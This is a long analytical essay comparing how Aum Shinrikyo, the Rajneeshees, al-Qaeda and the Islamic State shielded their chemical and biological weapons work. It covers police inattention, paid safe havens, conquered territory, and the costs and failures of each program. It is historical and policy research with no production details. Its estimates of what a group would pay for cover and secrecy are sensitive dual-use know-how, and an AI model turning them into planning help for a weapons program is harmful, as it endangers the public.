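Aum bought its land as a private owner and could not silence the neighbours. In May 1990 it used a front company to buy land in Namino, a village in southern Japan, and started building without the necessary permits. When residents found out who owned the land, the village denied the group telephone, water and sewerage services, shops refused to sell it food, and the schools turned away its children. In October the police arrested three leaders for fraud over the purchase and held them for about 50 days. The neighbours of Oak Ridge and Hanford had also been angry, but they could not cut off the Army's water or have its officers arrested.

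The group also bought a 500,000-acre sheep station in Western Australia, where it hoped to find uranium. When Asahara and 24 followers flew there in September 1993, customs officers searched their luggage and confiscated chemicals and equipment. The authorities fined two members 2,400 Australian dollars each for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft. A month later Australia refused new visas to the group, which sold the property within about a year.

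Buying supplies was easier in Japan, a large industrial economy where Aum could get most goods without importing them, and the group set up companies to order what it needed. It went to Russia for military equipment, including a surplus transport helicopter. Danzig and colleagues cite one scholar's report that an Aum leader told a court in 1997 that the group had obtained its plant design in Russia and given 10 million yen (about $80,000 at 1992 exchange rates) to Oleg Lobov, the secretary of Russia's Security Council. The researchers found no evidence that Russia had contributed to the group's method of making sarin, though they thought Russian information might have helped it plan the plant.

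Keeping members silent was Aum's hardest problem. The Manhattan Project could threaten employees with prison, but Aum had to use isolation, shared guilt and murder. When a doctor in the inner circle became depressed about a killing he had taken part in, Asahara shut him for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with recorded sermons playing day and night, and the doctor came out trusting him more. One member testified that Asahara always assigned several people to each crime so that they would watch one another.

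The group attacked people who threatened to expose it. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of followers, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. In 1994 and early 1995 the group killed a disobedient member and a man it suspected of informing the police. It also attacked another lawyer, a journalist, the head of a victims' association and an 83-year-old man who had sheltered five former members.

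One defector, who had helped murder the Sakamotos, fled with $1.5 million of the group's money around the time of the election. He then negotiated with Asahara, demanding part of it in return for keeping quiet. Facts and Details relates that in 1990 a member offered the police a map of the Sakamotos' graves. It quotes Kainaka, a former senior prosecutor who led the later investigations, as saying that Japan had no plea bargaining or immunity. He thought that with them, the police might have arrested Asahara and other leaders much sooner. Japanese law therefore reduced what the group had to pay for silence, because a guilty member had little to gain from confessing.

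### The warnings

The authorities had more than five years of warnings before the raids of March 1995.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | The Sakamoto family vanished, and an Aum badge lay in their flat | Police called on the group 16 days after the murders, when Asahara was in Germany |
| October 1990 | Namino residents protested about the land purchase | Police arrested three leaders for fraud but did not learn of the weapons work |
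| Summer 1993 | Tokyo residents complained of a foul smell from an Aum building | Police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until 1995 |
| April 1994 | Lawyers reported Asahara's sermons about sarin to the police | No raid followed |
| June 1994 | Sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto and fatally injured an eighth | Police focused on a resident who had weedkiller at home |
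| July 1994 | Neighbours of the compound near Mount Fuji complained of a strange smell | No raid followed |
| September–October 1994 | Lawyers reported drug use in initiations, then a lynching | No raid followed |
| November 1994 | An accident at the plant caused a second release | Police tested soil outside the compound and found traces of sarin production |
| 1 January 1995 | The press reported the soil results | Police did not raid the compound for another eleven weeks |
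| February 1995 | Members kidnapped and killed a notary's clerk in Tokyo | A fingerprint led police to plan a raid for 22 March |

These events took place in several prefectures, each with its own police force. Sakamoto lived in Kanagawa, the smell came from a building in Tokyo, Matsumoto is in Nagano and the plant was in Yamanashi. Each force could treat its own case as local, and the lawyers who had worked out much of what had happened had no power to conduct searches.

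The Matsumoto attack comes closest to a private version of the accident at Sverdlovsk. Aum was trying to kill judges who were about to rule in a land dispute, which gave it an obvious connection to the victims' neighbourhood, yet the police took nearly nine months to reach its compound. If that delay was possible after eight deaths, investigators may have needed more than the estimated few weeks to trace a private Compound 19. The cases differ, though, because the Matsumoto attackers came by truck, so the pattern of deaths led back to a car park rather than the plant.

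Aum's own methods of enforcing silence finally brought in the police. Members kidnapped the notary's clerk to find a relative of his who had quit the group, and one of the kidnappers left a fingerprint. Aum created evidence against itself with each murder and kidnapping, which a state avoids when it prosecutes a leaker.

### The raid and the attack

The press report on New Year's Day frightened the leaders into destroying their stock of chemicals and disguising the plant, partly by placing Buddhist statues at its entrance. The clean-up lasted until the end of February. When the leaders learned a raid was coming, they planned the subway attack in two days. They chose lines near the police headquarters and hurriedly made new sarin, which was about half as potent as the batch used at Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues think the attack would have killed more people if the group had kept its purer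 stock.

Fear of a raid led Aum to get rid of most of its weapons in January, then to attack in March with what it could still make. Iraq and Iran responded to exposure by denying, delaying and bargaining, because inspectors needed either the government's consent or the threat of war. Aum, however, had only a few days before police would arrive with warrants.

Around 2,000 police officers searched the group's centres, and between 22 March and 16 May they arrested more than 200 members. Tokyo's public prosecutor petitioned to dissolve the religious corporation on 30 June. The district court ordered the dissolution on 30 October, and the high court upheld the order on 19 December. By then another order had frozen all the group's assets so that an administrator could sell them. Japan hanged Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

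Even then, the government left the organisation itself alone. In July 1996 the Public Security Agency asked for a 1952 law against subversive groups to be applied to Aum, which would have banned it from recruiting and raising funds. A commission refused the following January because it saw too little evidence of future danger. Parliament had already amended the Religious Corporations Law in December 1995. The amendment put religions active in more than one prefecture under the education ministry, required all religious corporations to submit annual accounts, and allowed officials to question them. Most religious bodies objected to losing a freedom because of one group's crimes. Mullins reports a suspicion that some politicians really wanted to weaken Soka Gakkai, Japan's largest new religion, which backed their opponents.

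### How secrecy damaged the work

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that working covertly helps protect a weapons program but also makes it less effective. People learn much of the necessary skill by working side by side over a long time, and secrecy splits up teams, forces them to move and keeps them away from experts who could correct their mistakes.

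Roughly a dozen insiders carried out Aum's crimes and did most of its weapons work. The group could not advertise for specialists, so it chose from people it already trusted. It put the biological work under a man who had trained in virology, although the work involved bacteria. His products harmed nobody, and every biological attack failed. He blamed the equipment, others blamed the bacteria, and no outside expert could settle the question. He kept his post because he ranked high in the religion.

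Hiding the program also delayed it. After the arrests at Namino, the leaders expected a police raid, so they dismantled the site and removed all traces of weapons work. The biological program did not restart until 1992. In 1993, complaints about the smell in Tokyo led them to stop and move the work to the countryside. The police had found nothing on either occasion, so these delays were in addition to any risk of discovery.

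Other researchers put more of the blame on the group itself. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the failures of its engineering projects to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and erratic leadership. Asahara and his scientists took many of their ideas from science fiction, including giant mirrors in space, and leaders often switched projects when one became difficult. Bleek thinks bungling hurt the biological work about as much as the difficulty of the task did. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes more broadly that killing on a large scale with biological agents may be much harder than many people had claimed.

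The effects of secrecy and bad leadership are difficult to separate here. Asahara's scientists made their own equipment partly to avoid attention and partly because they believed the group could do anything without outside help. A better-run group would have wasted less, but it would still have had to choose its experts from a small circle. The imprisoned doctor told Danzig and colleagues that the group would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. He had worked on the program and may have been right, but he was not a trained chemist, and his claim can't be tested.

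### A commune with its own police

Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh obtained something closer to a state's powers. In 1981 they bought a ranch of about 64,000 acres in Oregon, and the next year they incorporated part of it as a city, Rajneeshpuram, with its own council and police force. Oregon's attorney general sued in 1983, arguing that a city run by a religion violated the separation of church and state, and a federal judge ruled against the city in late 1985. In September 1984, during the case, members deliberately contaminated restaurant food in a nearby town and made 751 people ill, hoping to influence a county election. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The truth came out a year later, when state and federal investigators searched the commune after Rajneesh publicly accused his own aides. The city's police could keep order among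 residents and visitors, but they had no authority to turn away officers with a warrant.

### Cheap weapons or free cover?

Aum had no government behind it. Its largest weapons plant cost $30 million, but the sarin that killed 21 people in Matsumoto and Tokyo came from small laboratories that presumably cost far less. State budgets are therefore a poor guide to what a private group would need to spend for chemical weapons on that scale, and are probably much too high.

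But the group had five years of police inattention that it did not pay for. Each time outsiders came close, in 1990, 1993 and 1995, the work stopped or moved. Officers who had no idea what the site was for made a fraud arrest over a land deal, and that was enough to shut down both weapons programs. If the police had tested the Tokyo samples, or searched the compound after Matsumoto, they would probably have ended the program before the subway attack. Estimating another group's costs from what Aum spent therefore means assuming that the group will be equally lucky with the police. Danzig and colleagues doubt that anyone could now build such a large plant unnoticed.

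Officials' inattention to Aum differed from the protection that Iraq or the Soviet Union gave its scientists, because Aum did not control it and the police could end it at any time. It took little effort to get, since a few months of protests secured the registration and officials were already cautious towards all religions. A group can't reliably buy the same treatment, because it depends on what officials believe. Registration also gave Aum something to lose. Its leaders hid an accidental death in 1988 partly to protect the group's application, and the next year they killed a member who had witnessed the death.

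Aum's legal cover was not enough to make the program succeed on a larger scale. The biological attacks failed while the police were looking elsewhere, and the chemical plant broke down because of its own faults. The evidence suggests that a small laboratory needed little money and, in Japan at that time, little protection. The plant, which might have given Aum a capability close to a state's, also needed land, neighbours who tolerated the smell, and several more years without a search. The $30 million covered none of these, and the group ran out of time before the plant worked.

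## Al-Qaeda: paying a government for territory

Al-Qaeda, Osama Bin Ladin's Islamist organisation, made bargains with governments, whereas Aum Shinrikyo depended on police inattention that it could not control. Sudan gave al-Qaeda a safe haven in the early 1990s, and the Taliban, the movement that ruled most of Afghanistan, did so from 1996 to 2001. A safe haven is territory where a government or armed group shields an organisation from its enemies. Al-Qaeda spent little on unconventional weapons, so its budget does not show what they cost. But it paid the Taliban in cash, and American investigators later estimated how much.

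### Sudan, 1991–1996

In 1989 a coalition that included the National Islamic Front seized power in Sudan. According to the 9/11 Commission, the Front's leader, Hassan al-Turabi, urged Bin Ladin to move his whole organisation there. Bin Ladin agreed to help the new government fight southern separatists and to build roads. In return, he could use Sudan as a base for business and for preparing attacks. The CIA's *Terrorism* (1996), a raw, unevaluated report, describes a more specific exchange, in which Bin Ladin would fund civil defence and build a road from Khartoum to Port Sudan in return for land.

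Bin Ladin arrived in 1991, and his construction company built the road. He was reputed to own 35 companies in Sudan, but he may never have owned some of them, and others were small or unprofitable. *Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money*, a chapter of a 9/11 Commission staff study, suggests that he may have invested to gain influence with the government rather than to earn money. Al-Qaeda members who worked for the companies also bought weapons and equipment abroad, so the businesses gave the group some freedom to import.

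The bargain weakened as the United States, Egypt, Libya and others increasingly pressed Sudan to stop sheltering armed groups. In June 1995, Egyptian militants whom Sudan had sheltered and Bin Ladin had helped tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. Sudan refused to hand over three suspects, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in April 1996. Meanwhile, supporters of President Omar al-Bashir were pushing Turabi's supporters aside. The government told Bin Ladin that it would no longer shelter Libya's enemies, and he had to send his Libyan followers away. He was also running short of money, partly because officials had become less helpful and his business costs had risen.

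Sudan then tried to gain something by expelling him. In February 1996 its officials began asking the United States and other governments what would ease the pressure. They offered to send Bin Ladin to Saudi Arabia if the Saudis would pardon him, but the Saudis had revoked his citizenship and did not want him back. A Sudanese minister later claimed that his government had also offered him to the United States, but the 9/11 Commission found no credible evidence of this. On 19 May 1996 Bin Ladin left for Afghanistan.

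The Sudanese government cancelled the registration of Bin Ladin's main companies and put some up for sale. A senior al-Qaeda prisoner later told interrogators that the government had taken everything, and the Commission concluded that Bin Ladin left with practically nothing. The only figure for the loss comes from Bin Ladin. The Jerusalem Post's *Al Qaida leader bin Laden left 29 million inheritance for jihad* describes a handwritten note, which American officials date to the late 1990s, dividing up about $29 million that he said he had in Sudan. If he was right and never recovered the money, his five years there cost him about $6 million a year, in addition to the cost of the road.

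He may well have exaggerated. His family paid him about $1 million a year from 1970 until 1993 or 1994, so $29 million is more than it gave him in total. He may have counted donors' money too, or valued the companies at what he hoped they were worth.

### The price of the Afghan haven

At first, Bin Ladin was too poor to pay the Taliban much. After some months he rebuilt his network of donors, mainly in Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states, and began paying the Taliban for safe haven. The staff study says al-Qaeda "probably" paid $10 million to $20 million a year, or about $18 million to $36 million in 2026 dollars.

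| American estimates of al-Qaeda's spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Whole organisation, per year before September 2001 | about $30 million |
| Payments to the Taliban, per year | $10–20 million |
| September 11 attacks | $400,000–500,000 |
| Bombings of two US embassies in East Africa, 1998 | about $10,000 |
| Whole organisation, per year after the Taliban's defeat | a few million dollars |

The study includes the payments in the $30 million budget, so they took between one third and two thirds of it. A year of payments cost 20 to 50 times as much as the September 11 attacks.

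The 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* estimates the cost of the attacks without the camps where al-Qaeda selected and trained the hijackers, because the camps existed independently of the plot. It says any estimate of the extra cost of training the hijackers would be little more than a guess. This is a sensible way to cost one plot, but it means that Zhang's scale of attackers, which includes the September 11 plot, counts neither the camps nor the territory they stood on.

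Both the $30 million and the later figure of a few million are intelligence estimates, not numbers from al-Qaeda's accounts, and the study calls the later one tentative. The 9/11 Commission's *Government Efforts Before and After the September 11 Attacks* quotes Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, who said he had asked the CIA for six years what al-Qaeda's annual budget was and never got an answer. Much of the early information came from one defector. For years the CIA wrongly believed that Bin Ladin had inherited $300 million. Information improved after 2002, mostly because captured members talked, but prisoners can lie and their knowledge goes out of date.

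*Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, gives inconsistent figures for the payments. Its summary puts them at about $20 million a year and describes support for the Taliban as al-Qaeda's largest single expense, while its chapter on al-Qaeda's money gives a range of $10 million to $20 million. The commissioners did not approve the study's text, but their final report also uses that range.

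CBS News' *Bin Laden Said To 'Own' Taliban* relays a Washington Post report from soon after the attacks that Bin Ladin had given the Taliban $100 million over five years, or $20 million a year, including military aid. The report may rest on some of the same intelligence, so the agreement between the figures is only weak confirmation.

### A bargain no court will enforce

A group that pays a government for protection can't sue if the government takes the money and breaks the deal. The government controls its own courts, and no foreign court would uphold a contract to shelter terrorists. The deal therefore lasts only as long as the government expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

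Suppose V is what the host expects from future payments and services, G is what it would gain from other governments by expelling its guest, including relief from sanctions, and A is the value of the property it could seize. If it cares only about these gains, the host keeps the bargain while

V > G + A.

Bin Ladin may have invested in Sudan to win the government's favour, but his investments also gave it a reason to get rid of him, since it could keep the roads he had built and confiscate his companies. By early 1996 his money was running short, which lowered V, and Sudan wanted relief from foreign pressure, which raised G.

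In Afghanistan, al-Qaeda spent money as fast as it came in, and investigators found no sign of a central reserve. If the Taliban had expelled Bin Ladin, they would have lost a yearly income and found little cash to seize. Al-Qaeda had no savings to invest, so it had to pay by the year, but this also suited it better than investing. The Taliban came under UN sanctions too, but they did not expel him. Two cases can't test the inequality, which also treats a divided government as a single decision-maker comparing sums of money.

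A host government has more difficulty cheating a group that can move elsewhere. In 1999, when relations with the Taliban were reportedly strained, Iraqi officials reportedly offered Bin Ladin a haven. He declined, apparently because he thought Afghanistan still suited him better. Moving also carried risks. When he left Sudan, he lost his property and many followers, because some members used the move as a chance to go their own way.

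The host can't sue over a broken bargain either, but the Taliban had armed men to enforce their side of it. Bin Ladin had promised the Taliban's leaders that he would be discreet, but in March 1997 he gave CNN an inflammatory interview. Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, then "invited" him to move to Kandahar, where he was probably easier to control. In February 1999, according to a Washington Post account repeated in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, an American official warned the Taliban that they would answer for anything Bin Ladin did. Taliban forces immediately moved him to a remote place and took away his satellite communications. Al-Qaeda had its own fighters, but it could hardly use them against the government that sheltered it.

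### What the payments bought

The Taliban resisted international pressure to expel Bin Ladin or hand him to a third country, so no foreign police force could arrest him or search his camps. Al-Qaeda members could enter and leave without visas, import vehicles and weapons, and use defence ministry number plates, and the state airline carried their cash. American intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in camps that Bin Ladin supported between 1996 and the September 11 attacks, though no more than a few hundred seem to have joined al-Qaeda.

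The payments did not hide Bin Ladin's presence in Afghanistan from American officials, and in August 1998, after the embassy bombings, the United States fired cruise missiles at camps there.

Al-Qaeda's attempts to get unconventional weapons achieved little in Sudan or Afghanistan. In Sudan, a military officer from an earlier government offered to sell it weapons-grade uranium for $1.5 million, about three times what the September 11 attacks later cost. Al-Qaeda apparently bought the cylinder, then found it was bogus. Because the deal was illegal, it had no more recourse against the seller than against a host government. In Afghanistan, the group had a small chemical and biological program. After the invasion, American investigators judged the biological work more advanced than they had expected, but al-Qaeda had not produced a weapon capable of mass casualties.

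Five years of safe haven were therefore not enough for al-Qaeda. But al-Qaeda spent most of its budget on the Taliban, salaries and camps for ordinary fighters, so its experience is weak evidence of what a haven could do for a group that put most of its money into such weapons. At the rate al-Qaeda paid, the $30 million that went into Aum's main chemical plant would have rented a haven for eighteen months to three years.

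American forces and their Afghan allies attacked in October 2001, and by December the Taliban had lost power. Al-Qaeda lost its camps and stopped paying. The protection it had bought depended on the strength of the Taliban government, which could keep out police but not the American air force. Al-Qaeda's haven lasted about three months after September 11, while Iran kept its enrichment program for almost 23 years after outsiders exposed its plant at Natanz.

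The Taliban had not been fully independent before that either. The Commission thought it unlikely that Bin Ladin could have returned to Afghanistan in 1996 if Pakistan had disapproved. Pakistani intelligence officers reportedly introduced him to the Taliban's leaders, apparently hoping that his camps would train fighters for Kashmir, which Pakistan disputes with India. The price of the haven therefore excludes whatever it took to keep Pakistan's government satisfied.

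Al-Qaeda survived without the haven on perhaps a tenth of its former budget, and could still pay for attacks. Byman (2012), in *Afghanistan under the Taliban*, similarly argues that the group did not depend on the Taliban to survive, but that Taliban support was vital to many of its achievements.

### Money or shared belief?

Byman calls the Taliban a "highly energetic and enthusiastic" state sponsor by any sensible definition. Sponsors normally give money to the groups they support, but al-Qaeda paid the Taliban. The evidence supports reading these payments either as the purchase of a service or as part of an alliance in which both sides shared what they had.

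Money may help explain why the Taliban sheltered Bin Ladin, because they came to need it. They relied on al-Qaeda for a growing share of their arms, goods and vehicles, and even for social projects. Some of the money went to senior officials personally. When other Taliban leaders objected to Bin Ladin, Mullah Omar stood by him, and the Commission links this partly to the benefits Bin Ladin brought. Milton Bearden, a former CIA officer quoted in Dawn, thought the Taliban had been asking the Americans for help in giving Bin Ladin up. If he was right, they were probably not sheltering him purely from conviction.

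But the Taliban protected Bin Ladin before he could pay and remained close to al-Qaeda after he stopped. The National Security Archive (2021), an American research group that publishes declassified documents, quotes a 2008 military intelligence summary that called separating the two "a pretty farfetched concept". In July 2022, less than a year after the Taliban retook Kabul, an American drone killed Bin Ladin's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house there. In 2001 the Taliban risked their government rather than give up Bin Ladin, who was worth at most $20 million a year to them. They may have misjudged what the United States would do, but if they had been interested only in money, they would have been looking for a way to end the arrangement.

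Al-Qaeda also provided the Taliban with soldiers. A State Department report from October 2001 describes a brigade of foreign fighters loyal to Bin Ladin, probably between 500 and 2,500 strong, that fought the Taliban's enemies in small groups. Barbara Elias, a political scientist whose analysis the Archive summarises, adds that al-Qaeda ran training camps and vetted foreign volunteers better than the Taliban could. The cash estimates leave out most of this help, so they understate what al-Qaeda gave in return for its haven.

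Shared belief alone was not enough to secure Al-Qaeda's haven in Sudan. Turabi was an Islamist who wanted many of the same things as Bin Ladin, but his sympathy stopped helping once Bashir's supporters displaced him. In Afghanistan the sympathetic leader was also the ruler, and he stayed in power until the invasion. In both countries the haven depended on one leader keeping power, which neither money nor shared belief could guarantee.

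These doubts make $10 million to $20 million a year a less reliable guide to what another group would have to pay. If the Taliban would have sheltered Bin Ladin for nothing, al-Qaeda paid more than it had to. A group with different beliefs, no fighters to lend and no history in the Afghan war would probably have had to pay more, and the Taliban might have refused it at any price. Al-Qaeda did not have to conquer its territory, as the Islamic State later did, but it had spent more than a decade, since the war against the Soviet Union, earning the trust that allowed it to pay for territory instead.

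## The Islamic State: taking territory by force

The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, took land with its own army, whereas al-Qaeda had paid the Taliban for the use of land. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and declared a caliphate, a state under religious rule, across parts of Iraq and Syria. It taxed the people there and kept payrolls until its enemies retook most of the land in 2017. It also made mustard gas and fired it at towns and troops.

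### What a captured city provided

The group's earlier history gives some idea of what territory added. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack 2017), a study in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, traces its chemical weapons work back through predecessors that held no cities. American-led forces captured one of their camps in 2003 and found a laboratory in Fallujah in 2004. A series of chlorine bombings ended in 2007 after a leader was arrested. In June 2013 Iraqi forces arrested five men who had set up three makeshift laboratories. A year later the group held Mosul, and thirteen months after that it carried out its first recorded mustard attack.

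Strack attributes the change to the group's secure territory, laboratory equipment in Mosul and easy access to industrial chemicals. The group also had more money and recruits, but these too came largely from the conquest.

The best evidence on the program's staff and budget comes from UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq. UNITAD's *ISIL (Da’esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* describes how the group occupied the University of Mosul and had its own scientists use the laboratories and stores. According to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, payroll records list more than 1,000 people in weapons production, and the group assigned hundreds to chemical weapons. It advertised for scientists and drew recruits from as far away as the United States, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had to choose its experts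 from people it already trusted.

The group ran this work much as a government would. OPCW (2024), a report by investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, describes how the army department sent requests to an executive committee, which approved them in writing. The treasury then paid the arms committee for raw materials.

The arms committee had a budget of more than $1 million a month, plus extra funds for materials. The money also covered ordinary weapons and ammunition, so the share spent on chemical weapons is unknown. UNITAD gave its full report to Iraq's judiciary in confidence, and the public has only summaries.

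### The price of the army

The Islamic State needed an army to hold Mosul, and the army cost far more than the weapons work. *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), from ICSR, a research centre at King's College London, estimates that the group's income fell from as much as $1.9 billion in 2014 to at most $870 million in 2016. The group's main sources of income were taxes and fees; oil; and looting, confiscations and fines, all of which depended on territory. The report found no hard evidence that foreign donations were still significant.

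Leaked accounts from the Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor allow a rough check. *Jihadists face cash crisis*, an article on these accounts, reports receipts of $8,438,000 for one month, 45 percent of them from confiscated property. At that rate, the province would have raised about $100 million a year. If each of the 19 provinces that OPCW counted in 2015 had raised as much, the total would have been $1.9 billion. Deir ez-Zor was probably the richest province, so regular income was likely lower, though some money may have gone straight to the central treasury.

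Al-Tamimi (2016), a researcher who published some of the accounts, estimates that roughly two-thirds of spending went on the army, mostly on bases and on fighters' pay and benefits. If the group spent everything it took in, its army cost up to $580 million in 2016. That is nearly 50 times the arms committee's basic budget, and roughly 30 to 60 times what al-Qaeda had paid each year for its haven.

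How much of this to count as a cost of the chemical program is a matter of judgement. The group wanted an empire and would have paid its fighters even if it had no interest in chemical weapons. But a group that wanted only a safe laboratory could not have held Mosul with an army one-fiftieth the size. Lane made a similar observation about seventeenth-century provinces.

By these estimates, the territory brought in about one and a half times what the army cost, so conquest could pay for itself while there was more to seize. King's College London's *The state of ISIS finances revealed* describes a business model that relied on constant expansion for new people to fine and new property to take. The expansion stopped, and by November 2016 the group had lost 62 percent of its peak territory in Iraq and 30 percent in Syria.

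Its fighters were paid less as a result. Islamic State Archives' *Note on conditions for marriage grant* concludes from internal documents that by October 2016 the group had cut most pay and allowances by a fifth. Monthly pay for a fighter with one wife and two children would have fallen from $170 to $136. By then the United States alone had spent about $8 billion on the war against the group, several times the group's largest estimated yearly income.

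### Losing the program

In August 2014, almost a year before the first recorded mustard attack, the United States began bombing the Islamic State in response to its advance and its massacres of civilians. The territory that protected the group's laboratories from the police therefore also exposed them to a bombing campaign that would have happened even if they had not existed. Aum, which held no territory, worked on its weapons for almost five years before anyone raided it for them.

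The Islamic State ruled Mosul but still had to hide its laboratories among houses there to avoid air strikes. The OPCW also reports that the group divided the work among separate locations. Aum had suffered similar disruption because it was hiding from the police.

An air strike in January 2015 killed Abu Malik, an engineer who had worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons program. In February 2016 American special forces captured Suleiman al-Afari, a leading figure in the Islamic State's program, in a village north of Mosul. Over about a month he gave interrogators names and locations, and air strikes on the program followed. Information from prisoners had also helped police close the earlier laboratories.

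The attacks continued for a time after his capture. The group fired mustard-filled rockets at the town of Taza Khurmatu on 8 March, and recorded chemical attacks peaked in April, with eight that month. The group had presumably already made and distributed some of the weapons. Strack judges that the strikes badly damaged the program well before the group lost Mosul.

Iraqi forces cut Mosul off from the rest of the caliphate in late 2016 and retook it in the middle of 2017. The last recorded chemical attack in Syria came on 8 January 2017, and 11 of the year's 12 recorded attacks in Iraq were in Mosul. Strack found none between the time the group lost the city and October 2017, when he finished his study, even though the group was also losing Raqqa, its main city in Syria. He concluded that it had no other production sites. An American official had said in May that a new chemical weapons cell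 was forming in the Euphrates valley, but it had not carried out any attacks by October.

Defeat also exposed the Islamic State's records. The group had kept careful accounts of its payments and orders, which investigators used to reconstruct its chain of command. UNITAD's *Eighth report of the Special Adviser and Head* (2022) says the team had digitised over 4.5 million pages of evidence held by Iraqi courts. By contrast, the KGB could confiscate hospital records after the Sverdlovsk leak because the Soviet state still controlled the city.

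Outside its own territory, the group faced ordinary policing. UNITAD reports that Iraqi authorities may have stopped four attempted chemical attacks in Baghdad between June and August 2016. In July 2017 Australian police broke up a plot in Sydney, directed by a member of the group in Syria, to release a toxic gas.

### Land without recognition

No government recognised the Islamic State as a state. Iraq and Syria remained the lawful sovereigns of the land it held, so it could not sign treaties, sit in the United Nations or obtain an export licence in its own name. It could move people and materials freely between the parts of Iraq and Syria it controlled, but not beyond them.

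OPCW investigators acknowledged the "State-like functions" of the Islamic State, which had a government and an army, but found that it was an armed group "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". As a party to the war, it was still bound by the ban on using chemical weapons. Syria kept its treaty duty to prohibit such weapons anywhere on its territory, including land it had lost. The Islamic State therefore had obligations under international law but none of a state's protection from attack.

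Iraq's government had asked for foreign help, which gave the coalition a legal basis for bombing Mosul. Syria's government had not asked, and other governments disagreed about whether the strikes there were lawful. They disagreed about Syria's rights, and none claimed that the Islamic State had any. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, the Security Council condemned the strike. The condemnation did not undo the damage, but it shows that bombing a recognised state has diplomatic consequences, which the coalition did not face in Mosul.

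The Syrian government also used chemical weapons in the war. The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria, and attributed 2 percent to the Islamic State and nearly all the rest to President Bashar al-Assad's government (Connecticut Public, 2019). Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. His forces continued to use chemical weapons even after inspectors removed the last of his declared stocks in June 2014, the month Mosul fell.

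The United States fired missiles at Syrian government sites in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. The strikes were brief, and Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria* (Rozei, 2024) describes Russia and Iran defending his government at a Security Council meeting in March 2024. Recognition of his government and Russia's aircraft and troops in Syria both protected him. Recognition allowed him to invite those forces openly, accept inspectors and bargain over what the inspectors could see.

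### Attacks and casualties

Counts of the Islamic State's chemical attacks differ mainly because researchers required different amounts of proof. IHS Markit's *Islamic State chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria* (2017), the data behind Strack's study, relies on local news and social media reports, many of them unverified. A joint panel of the United Nations and the OPCW was much stricter. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the panel examined nine chemical attacks in Syria and initially found enough evidence to assign responsibility for three, one of them to the Islamic State.

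| Source of the count | Where | Attacks by the Islamic State |
|---|---|---|
| IHS Markit | Iraq | 48 |
| UN investigators, reported by UN News | Iraq | at least 13, and 35 unconfirmed |
| IHS Markit | Syria | 28 |
| Berlin researchers, reported by Connecticut Public | Syria | about 7 |
| Syrian Network for Human Rights, reported by Rozei | Syria | 5 |
| UN-OPCW panel and later OPCW investigators | Syria | 3 |

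The two counts for Iraq are both 48 if unconfirmed attacks are included, perhaps because they draw on the same reports. The counts for Syria differ much more, and the true number could be anywhere between the strictest and the loosest.

In the attack that UN investigators studied most closely, the Islamic State fired 42 projectiles at Taza Khurmatu, at least 27 of which contained mustard. Two children died and thousands of people sought treatment. The group also fired mustard shells at Marea in Syria on 1 September 2015, and the OPCW identified 11 people with symptoms. ASIL reports that by December 2021 UNITAD had identified more than 3,000 victims of the group's chemical attacks. Researchers have confirmed only a handful of deaths, though counts are incomplete. Aum, a far smaller and poorer group, killed 21 people in its two sarin attacks.

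Strack judges that chemical shells were no more lethal than ordinary ones. They mainly frightened soldiers and slowed them down. By early 2017 small drones carrying explosives had much the same effect and were cheaper and easier to use.

### Skill, priorities or time

A shortage of skill explains part of this poor result. Several recruits had reportedly worked for Saddam's chemical weapons program, but Strack found no confirmation that any had been senior, and no evidence that the group made a nerve agent. Al-Afari was first reported to be one of Saddam's former weapons experts, but later reports describe him as a geologist from an Iraqi ministry. OPCW's analysis of the mustard used at Marea also pointed to improvised production rather than a state's industrial program. The group had captured laboratories and hundreds of people on its payroll, but evidently too few of them were experienced.

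The group may also have given other things priority over chemical weapons. Its arms committee's basic budget was about $12 million a year, between 0.6 and 1.4 percent of the highest income estimates for 2014 and 2016. The group boasted about its drones, but its main magazines and newspaper seem not to have mentioned its chemical weapons. *Islamic State and Al-Nusra* (Chapman 2017) compares the group with Al-Nusra, another jihadist group in the Syrian war. Al-Nusra had a similar ability to carry out basic chemical attacks and similar religious justifications, but used chemical weapons differently. Ability alone therefore does not determine how much a group uses them.

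However, the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, authorised the use of chemical weapons and personally ordered the attack on Taza Khurmatu. A letter of July 2016 offered fighters ten silver coins for using chemical weapons. The reward shows that the leaders wanted more chemical attacks, but it also suggests that commanders in the field needed persuading.

Lack of time is harder to separate from lack of skill, because a program with more time can train its own people. The group held Mosul for three years and was under air attack for almost all of them. Iraq's nuclear program had about a decade before the 1991 war, and the Soviet biological program had more than sixty years. With another ten years, the Islamic State might have trained better chemists or decided that ordinary weapons were more useful. Taking Mosul gave the group its laboratories, but it also meant war with Iraq and the governments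 that supported it, which made a decade of undisturbed work unlikely.

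## What the four protections would cost to replace

None of the seven programs described so far bought all four protections. The states had most of them by right, and the groups without a state got some by registering as a religion, paying a government or conquering a city.

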